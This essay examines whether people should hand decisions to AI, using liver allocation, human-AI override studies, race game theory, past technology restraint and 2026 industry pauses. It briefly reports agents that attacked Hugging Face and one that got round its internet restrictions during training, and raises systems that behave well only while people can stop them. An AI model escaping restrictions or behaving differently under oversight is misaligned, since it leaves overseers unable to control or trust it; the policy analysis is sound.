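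Kulveit complained that this lets a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom answered that we can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that he doesn't expect the real decision to come from an ideal or fully legitimate process. He may be right about the process, but that doesn't give a company permission to risk other people's lives.

People impose risks on strangers without asking every time they drive. We accept this because the danger to any one stranger is tiny, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and a court can make a careless driver pay. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the danger to each person would be large, and nobody would be left to pay or receive damages.

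The best reply is that a ban also binds people who never agreed to it. A woman dying of motor neurone disease might gladly accept a large risk for a cure, and a government that stopped AI would deny her that chance. But while she could try an experimental drug without endangering her neighbours, superintelligence would put them at risk too, and they couldn't opt out. When people disagree about something that must bind them all, they usually look for a fair procedure, such as a vote with some protection for the minority. Nobody has set up such a procedure for AI, where a company in California can impose a risk on farmers in Kenya.

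## Who should have the last word when machines decide better?

People can hand over a decision to a machine by degrees. Allocating donor livers is a good example, because livers are scarce, a computer can compare more patients than any surgeon can, and a bad choice may kill a patient. British hospitals already use a formula to rank patients, though surgeons can turn down livers they are offered. The table shows four ways to use a more capable AI system.

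| Arrangement | What happens when a liver becomes available | How people can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system recommends a patient and a surgeon chooses | The surgeon ignores the recommendation |
| Override | The system assigns the liver unless a surgeon objects in time | The surgeon blocks the assignment |
| Binding decision | The system assigns the liver and the hospital must comply | Parliament changes the law |
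| Irrevocable grant | The system assigns the liver and the hospital must comply | Nobody can |

*Handover* means giving AI systems binding authority over decisions that people or their institutions now make. It can happen without anyone choosing it. A surgeon who has thirty seconds to object to an AI's decision at three in the morning has a formal right to override it but little chance to use that right. If hospitals dismiss everyone who knows how to allocate livers, Parliament can still repeal the law that gave the job to an AI, but patients will die if it does. Altman has said that developers must account for accidental as well as intentional transfers of control, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* (2026).

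### The dispute of November 2026

Altman spent much of November arguing against handing control to AI. On the 2nd he told an audience in Abu Dhabi that there "should not be a handoff to AI", and that he couldn't believe this position set OpenAI apart from other AI companies, according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). In a post on X that week he said the need for human control should "ultimately constrain AI progress". He also objected to a future in which people do whatever AI systems consider worth rewarding, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* (2026). He didn't name Anthropic, but Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* had mentioned a roughly similar economy as one possibility.

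Others described handover as something many AI researchers already expect. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who thought a superintelligence would end up ruling humanity and hoped it would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it was better than everyone dying and saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. Teslo's impression that such views are common in San Francisco is anecdotal, since she had lived there for three weeks. Dean Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, named the view in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay he published as his own opinion. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

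Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give superintelligent systems some of its decision-making power. Her unnamed sources said some employees had come to agree that people will hand over authority, and in many cases should. Someone can predict this handover and still dread it. Ball told her that people who hold the view "don't always think it's good".

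Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In a *New York Times* interview in February, Amodei said that people would want to "turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake, once society has had time to adapt. The same month he said democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries had them. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. But he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

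Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. For more than two thousand years, he wrote, people have defended autocracy by claiming that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts the claim, but thinks even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He applied the same argument to government by AI, which he called "a terrible idea".

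He distinguished governing from automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks automation will save many lives, but he would accept limits on it where AI builds its own successors or destroys jobs too quickly. He also warned against carelessly trusting AI's work on alignment.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks. But he did address the one about weapons, pointing out that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let the American military use its current models in autonomous weapons. He didn't explain the phrase "turn it over", though it fits his distinction if he was thinking of cases like driving. His limit on AI that builds AI is vaguer. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and Amodei didn't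 say how much further this should go.

Amodei also accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei. The charge is fair about products, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that do long tasks with little supervision, but it is less fair about policy. OpenAI has since proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would be a real difference if the company kept to it.

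Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thinks the report was unfair to Anthropic. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he says the denial matches everything he knows of Amodei's public record, and that anyone who lets Claude write a program has already let it make some decisions. He suspects the complaints from "top AI executives" came largely from OpenAI. Since the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how many people at Anthropic favour handover or which decisions they would hand over.

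Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, objected to both sides. He thinks Amodei's promise of democratic control comes too late, since no one voted to build the technology and he doubts that any public would have. He also noted that Amodei, in an interview, called joint oversight by several democracies "the work of years", although Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive in 2027. Lovely accepts that people might sensibly let machines take over where they are better at getting what everyone wants, and gives the example of robot surgeons. But he sees a great difference between a patient choosing a robot surgeon and a few technologists making that choice permanently for everybody.

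Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is useful, but many decisions involve both. A system that allocates livers has to check whether a liver is the right size for a patient, which is a task, but every day it also has to decide whether a 30-year-old should come before a sicker 60-year-old, which is a question of public policy.

### What a veto can cost

The argument for handing decisions to machines is strongest where everyone agrees on the aim and the machine has a long record of achieving it. According to Mills, supporters inside Anthropic argue, for example, that once statistics show driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all.

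Suppose a country allocates 1,000 livers a year, and each mistake causes a death that a better choice would have prevented. Surgeons working alone make 100 mistakes, while an AI system makes 50. If surgeons can override the system, they catch 40% of its mistakes, which saves 20 people. But they also overturn 4% of its 950 good decisions, which kills 38. The override therefore raises the number of deaths from 50 to 68 a year.

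| Deaths from mistakes each year | System is wrong in 5% of cases | System is wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons decide alone | 100 | 100 |
| System decides, surgeons can override | 68 | 46 |
| System's decision binds | 50 | 10 |

The override becomes more harmful as the system improves, because the system makes fewer mistakes for surgeons to catch, but they still overturn good decisions. For the override to break even, surgeons could overturn no more than about 2% of the weaker system's good decisions, or 0.4% of the better system's.

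A supporter of handover can fairly ask what justifies those extra deaths. If a doctor ignored a better test because he preferred his own judgment, his patients' families would call it negligence. A human veto can also introduce bias, since a surgeon may favour a patient he knows or one who argues well. Transplant services adopted common rules partly to prevent this.

Aviation has already moved towards giving machines the last word. In July 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. Automatic collision-warning systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who didn't know this, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed him, the aircraft collided and 71 people died. International rules now state clearly that pilots should follow the automatic system when it conflicts with the controller. But pilots still fly the aircraft, and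 the system has authority over only one manoeuvre, for less than a minute.

### How well people overrule machines

The made-up figures for the surgeons assume that surgeons reject good decisions more often than they correct bad ones. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combines 370 relevant results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. That loss was small but clear, at 0.23 standard deviations.

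The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, while people using the AI reached 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. People who knew the subject could apparently tell when to trust the machine, but those who most needed its help could not. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and in most of them a person made the final choice in every case, so they test advice more directly than override.

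Doctors show a similar pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written its instructions carefully and supplied all the facts of each case, which doctors on a ward have to gather themselves.

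*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and concluded that it would often be better to assign each X-ray to either the radiologist or the machine alone. A transplant service could do the same, leaving decisions about routine livers to the machine and decisions about unusual ones to surgeons.

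Algorithms have predicted defendants' behaviour better than judges in simulations, but that doesn't show what happens when judges receive the predictions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines real sentencing decisions in Virginia, where judges received scores for how likely convicted people were to offend again. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

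Part of the reason was that judges were lenient to young defendants, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend. In a study that counts only reoffending, this leniency would look like an error. But the judges may have thought that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. The score didn't measure blame, so blame could affect the sentence only through the judges' discretion.

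People also differ greatly in how well they use a veto. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A court that could identify these judges might give the veto only to them, which would keep most of the veto's benefit and prevent much of its harm.

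In the United States, a computer ranks patients for each donated kidney, but a transplant surgeon can veto the match by declining the kidney on a patient's behalf. Husain, King and colleagues (2019) found that patients who died waiting had typically received about 16 offers. Surgeons often declined for good reasons, such as a kidney in poor condition, and the study can't show how many of these patients an earlier kidney would have saved. But many patients didn't know that anyone had declined a kidney for them, so a human veto doesn't guarantee that the person most affected has a say.

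### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that expertise doesn't give anyone the right to rule. His reply to would-be expert rulers is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He holds that lawmaking authority must be justified in terms that every reasonable point of view can accept. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so even real experts can't claim authority because of their expertise. A patient passed over for a liver transplant could likewise accept that the allocation system is usually right and still ask who gave it the power to decide.

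Estlund holds that democratic decisions have authority partly because democracy tends to do better than chance, so competence matters to his argument too. Democracies also give binding powers to judges and central banks. A parliament could give an AI system similar power to allocate livers, and the system's authority would then come from the vote rather than from its accuracy. So Estlund's argument allows some binding decisions by machines. It counts most heavily against an irrevocable grant of power, because people born later would live under a ruler they had no part in choosing and could not remove.

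We have a practical reason to keep the power to take authority back from machines. For about two decades, American laboratories used formulas that reported better kidney function for Black patients than for others with the same blood test result, so Black patients joined the transplant list later. Transplant authorities banned these formulas in 2022 and then ordered hospitals to credit patients with the time they had lost, which moved more than 14,000 people up the list. Doctors had thought the adjustment made the formulas more accurate, and it took years of argument to persuade them that it was unjust.

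Binding authority to override a system can be worth keeping even if it leads to some mistakes, because it can prevent harm from a rare, serious fault. Suppose the override that causes 18 deaths a year would prevent 600 if a software update made the system misread a blood test. It would be worth keeping if the chance of such a fault were more than 3% a year. At exactly 3%, a five-year trial would have an 86% chance of ending without one. A long safe record is therefore weak evidence about the failures that an override is most useful for, and even weaker evidence about a system that behaves well only while people can still stop it.

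Making the grant irrevocable would not save any additional patients. It would only stop a corrupt minister from repealing the system to help a friend. Countries protect central banks from such meddling by requiring a new law or a large majority to change their powers, which still leaves a way to correct a disaster.

The power to object to a machine is also of little use to people who can no longer judge its decisions. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain some of the fall.

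A transplant service could preserve its surgeons' skills by having them allocate some livers themselves. If they allocated 50 of the 1,000 livers and made twice as many mistakes as the system, about two or three more people would die each year. That is a real loss, though much smaller than the loss from letting surgeons override every decision, and the service would still have people able to notice that the system had gone wrong.

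Finally, someone has to choose a machine's aims. Britain's liver formula, introduced in 2018, estimates how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one, but it looks only five years ahead. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains how this limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Most patients of any age survive five years after a transplant, so a 30-year-old who might live another fifty years gets almost no credit for that. Older patients tend to be in more danger without a transplant, which puts them ahead. This can happen without anyone disliking the young. The people who chose the five-year limit settled a moral question for every patient on the list, and surgeons who follow the ranking carry out that choice.

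Supporters of handover can answer that the limit was at least written down, so outsiders could find it and complain. A surgeon's preferences are harder to inspect. This is a good argument for a formula but a weaker one for a large AI model, because nobody can yet read the model's aims from the numbers inside it.

### What the two sides would need to see

Altman, Wang and Amodei all say in public that AI should not govern people, and all three work for companies that automate more tasks each year. None of them defends giving AI authority that people could not take back. They disagree more about each other's motives than about practical decisions like those a transplant service makes. Their serious disagreement is with those who think people will hand control to AI whatever executives say.

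A surgeon can at least understand why a system chose one patient over another. With superintelligence, the person holding the veto would have to rely on other machines to explain what she was vetoing. The same problem is central to the argument that gradual disempowerment is a risk. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks people could stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to watch the others. Mowshowitz replies that this requires a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover is either unstable or worse, except not building superintelligence at all. If he is right, a company that rejects handover but keeps building superintelligence hopes to avoid handover without a plan for doing so.

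Trials could provide better evidence about ordinary systems. A transplant service could make the system's decisions binding in some regions, chosen at random, and allow overrides in others. It could record the reason for each override and what happened to the patients. If overrides led to more deaths year after year, and surgeons could not explain the overrides by any value that the public shared, defenders of the veto should give it up. The service could also plant errors in the system's recommendations, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients, much as airports test security staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If surgeons caught most of the large planted errors, supporters of binding decisions would have to count that in the veto's favour.

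If hospitals allocated livers without the system for one week each year, the drill would show whether Parliament could take back its authority in practice. Apollo Research, a research organisation, has proposed that AI companies regularly report to government how much of their own development work they have automated. These reports would help outsiders see whether people at Anthropic and OpenAI still make the decisions that both companies say must stay with people.

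## Does competition leave developers and states a choice?

Developers and governments that keep building dangerous AI often say they have no choice, because a rival would build it anyway. Whether that is a good excuse depends on how much the first builder gains, how likely a disaster is, and how sure each side is of what the other will do.

### A game for two builders

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to build superintelligence now or wait. If both wait, each gets a future worth 60 on some scale. If one or both build, there is a probability p that everyone is lost, which is worth 0. Otherwise, a developer that built alone gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both build and avoid that loss, each has an even chance of getting 100 or 20, for an expected value of 60. The table shows what one developer can expect from each choice.

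| Chance of disaster (p) | Rival waits: build | Rival waits: wait | Rival builds: build | Rival builds: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 60 | 42 | 14 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 60 | 6 | 2 |

At 30%, building is better whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore build and can expect 42 each, although each would get 60 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither can do better by waiting alone, since a developer that waits while the other builds gets only 14.

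When p is above 40%, a sole builder can expect less than 60, so a developer does better to wait if its rival waits. Two developers who trust each other then have no reason to break an agreement to wait. But a developer still does better to build if its rival builds, so two who distrust each other may both build.

If a rival is certain to build, building is worth 60(1 − p) to a developer and waiting is worth 20(1 − p). Building is worth three times as much as waiting whether p is 1% or 99%, because the developer faces the same danger either way.

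This result depends on being certain that the rival won't wait. If p is 50%, waiting is better as long as the chance that the rival waits is above about 67%. If p is 90%, a chance of about 7% is enough. Greater danger therefore makes waiting more attractive to anyone who thinks the rival might wait.

### How a race wears away caution

"Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build AI in which each team chooses how careful to be. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill at building AI after subtracting its precautions. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Teams also feel some enmity, e, which is 0 if a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to succeed itself, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

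When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader takes precautions equal to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, e is the enmity between teams, and full precautions count as 1. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes 30% of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader takes 60% and the chance of disaster is 40%. At 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution, even though it is still in a race.

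In this model, extra teams can make a disaster more likely because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. Information about rivals' progress can also raise the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners on safety. However, the model assumes that teams can't make agreements and that no government punishes a careless winner.

Tan models two players who watch the value of AGI rise and fall and each decide when to launch it. Investors who face a risky, irreversible decision usually do well to wait, because they may learn more. But in this race a player who waits may lose everything to the other. A disaster caused by the other would ruin the waiting player too, so the danger of disaster gives it no reason to wait. Tan finds a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational players launch even though they expect to lose by doing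 so. The region grows as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan also thinks smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the prize would remain.

Tan assumes that the player who comes second gets almost nothing, that the race has already begun, and that each player is sure the other will rush. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose before any race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of going first. The first game is consistent with both results, because Tan's model resembles the case where the rival is certain to build, and the 2025 model resembles the case where p is above 40%.

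The cancellation also requires that a second builder add no danger. If each builder instead has an independent probability p of destroying everyone, building against a rival certain to build is worth 60(1 − p)², which beats waiting only if p is below two-thirds. A developer that thinks p is higher should stay out, even if it is sure the rival will build.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the winner share the prize. If the winner in the first game had to give 20 of its 100 to the loser, waiting would become the best reply to waiting at any p above 25%, instead of 40%. The other is to make developers liable for the harm they do to everyone, including their rivals. Tan argues that this could deter developers from risking extinction, even though no court would survive to award damages for it. A developer can't tell at launch whether a badly aligned system would cause extinction or a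 disaster that people survive, so fear of having to pay for the second would discourage both. That argument seems right for a developer that expects to be rich enough to pay. Liability does less to deter a state, because courts can't easily force a state to pay.

### A rival may be open to persuasion

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. But they deny that America or China faces such an opponent, and argue that each can influence what the other does.

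This can reverse the answer. Take the first game with p at 50%, and suppose America thinks there is an even chance that China will wait whatever America does. Building is then worth 40 and waiting 35, so America should build. But suppose the chance that China will wait is 70% if America waits and 30% if America builds. Now waiting is worth 45 and building 36, so America should wait. The same influence would not be enough if p were 30%, since building would be worth about 50 and waiting 46. For a government that thinks the danger is moderate, waiting would be the better choice only if it had more influence over its rival or the prize were smaller.

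Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the prize is as large as supporters of racing suppose, since the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others. They add that the game leaves out the risk of attack, since a state that expects its rival to gain permanent supremacy has a reason to attack before that happens.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that spies and satellites can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength and expect to win a war. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's hidden submarines and so make a first strike tempting. Others think countermeasures would defeat such an attempt, or that spies would soon copy any advantage. Even a groundless fear of such a strike could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

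Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, while Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Rendall and colleagues are right, America's rush to win could provoke China into racing. But a government can change its mind or hide a programme, so America would have good reason to want proof of Chinese restraint before relying on it, and China would want the same from America.

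### What people do in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved her forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved her one and a half steps and paid more right away. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often she had chosen Unsafe. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group.

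The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%. A separate test of how much people disliked risk also did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to each other. When a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if their rival had just played Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to keep choosing it.

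The finding in the title is less secure. Players who were behind took more risks, but this effect only just passed the usual test of statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, against a cut-off of 0.05) and failed it in another (p = 0.113). It also depended on the player's own choice in the previous round. Patterns that researchers find after their predictions fail need a new experiment to confirm them.

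A setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a disaster would hurt both sides. Companies also have much more at stake than the players did. They can talk to each other and hire lawyers, and their employees can resign in protest. Still, the results give little reason to hope that more frightening estimates of the danger will slow a race by themselves. They do fit the idea that competitors are more likely to hold back when they can see a rival doing so.

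### Technologies that people held back

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who think the course of technology is largely fixed, say that countries give up a technology only when its benefits are too small and come too late. The research group AI Impacts has collected possible counterexamples, in which people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back.

One of these cases concerns group A streptococcus, a bacterium that causes sore throats and sometimes fatal heart disease. In the 1960s some children who had received an experimental vaccine against it developed rheumatic fever. From 1979 until the mid-2000s, an American regulation kept the bacterium out of vaccines. A working vaccine could have done a lot of good, since these infections killed around half a million people a year worldwide. Breaches would have been easy to see, because a company can't sell a vaccine without showing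 it to regulators. But no vaccine has reached the market in the two decades since the rule ended, so the rule may have delayed one less than it seems.

Molecular biologists gave up much less. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers join genes from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. About seven months later, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. The pause barely slowed the field, and bacteria were making human insulin by 1978.

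The rules came under strain when laboratories competed to be first. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing Harvard to copy the rat gene for insulin and used a piece of DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified as safe. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work, but the public learned of the breach only when a journalist reported it. Most laboratories depended on government grants, so officials could punish them, but nobody monitored their experiments.

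Countries gave up even less by banning human cloning, as dozens have. Scientists made 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep, and few parents would accept such odds for a child. A cloned baby also offers a state no military or economic advantage for decades, if ever. A genetic test could prove that a child was a clone, but only if someone knew which child to test. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and the world learned of it only after they were born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

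Nuclear arms control is a closer parallel to AI because it involved rival states and weapons that offered enormous power. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. America and Russia gave up little by making most of these cuts, since each could still destroy the other. Breaches were also fairly easy to detect, because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and from the late 1980s inspectors visited bases. But such restraint can lapse, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

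Restraint failed badly when inspectors could not check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992.

These cases partly support Barnett and colleagues. People most reliably gave up technologies when they had little to lose by it, whereas AI may be the largest prize ever. But the cases also show that it matters whether cheating can be detected, and governments can make it easier to detect. A large data centre is easier to spot than a biological weapons laboratory, but satellite images can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a new model, so inspectors would have to go in and check.

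### The first pauses of 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for slower development. It did not bind their employers or require any sacrifice from them, though Amodei later used its title for his own proposal.

In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. In September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions during a training run, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported. In a later OpenAI post on keeping people in control, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure, but a company that can't release its best new model must lose some sales.

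Anthropic also put off a training run. It told investors on 26 October that it was doing so to protect the model from theft, and there is no sign that it was copying OpenAI. It kept selling and released new versions of its two strongest models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article.

### Amodei's plan and who followed it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) explained why he now wanted to slow down. He thought the pause campaigners had asked for in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought developers could learn much more from present models, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical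 levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if they spent it on alignment.

His plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

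Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI promised to match it. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a rival following a safety measure. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and the access has fallen short of what the companies promised, according to thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in October, Anthropic did not let it compare how much computing power went to making models more capable and how much to making them safer. Almost nothing else would be more useful to an outsider trying to tell whether a company is slowing down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that safety experts roundly criticized the restrictions.

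Governments did less. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the companies gave up little by signing. Two weeks earlier, Trump had said that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI.

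America and China also agreed in September to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, which Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Amodei (2026) welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not require either to slow AI development.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

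In that second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no particular incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others are to follow.

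Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days if the new model is much more capable than the last. Developers could still use the older model while they wait, so the law would slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it. He also wants regulators to block models above certain capability levels unless they have better safeguards, though Diario TI notes that he gives no figures for these levels.

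American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Amodei said, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead. But the delay does little to slow its overall pace. METR estimates that pace at 1.9 times the old one, and if all progress stopped for six weeks in a year, it would fall only to about 1.7 times. Smaller research projects are in fact continuing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

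Investors weren't alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Funds tracking a large share index had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

More seriously, Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement there could bring legal trouble. It doesn't show that six weeks is long enough, and Anthropic alone will decide when the work is done. Diario TI adds that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

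Amodei believes such examples spread. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The evaluators are an example that supports his view. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up everyone else. It is also harder to get companies to compete over delays that lose them customers than over practices that attract recruits, which are easy to copy.

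Amodei still calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. thezvi replies that this is an objection to America pausing alone, and asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. The first game shows why the answer matters. If he would, the obstacle is distrust, which inspections could reduce. If he wouldn't, he thinks building AI is worth the danger whatever China does, and he should not cite China as the reason.

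Some politicians want a permanent stop. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### A ceiling measured by perplexity

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each level, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI did not promise a delay to match Anthropic's.

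Altman and Brockman said they wanted a market in which many companies can succeed, instead of a race with one winner. In the earlier models, such a market would mean a smaller prize for coming first and less enmity, both of which make caution easier. But UA.News observes that OpenAI does not say what should happen to a company that breaks the rules or what part governments should play. Amodei, by contrast, wants Congress to act.

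To decide when a model has reached a new level, OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each piece that comes next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came,

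perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely pieces of text. Lower is better. The measure suits OpenAI's purpose because it improves smoothly as models grow and, unlike exams, doesn't run out of hard questions.

Pachocki acknowledges that developers calculate perplexity in different ways. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in 100. One treats the word as a single piece, so its perplexity is 100. The other splits it into two pieces with a probability of one in ten each, so its perplexity is 10. The second model looks far better, although both predicted the word equally well. Developers could fix this by measuring uncertainty per letter on the same secret text.

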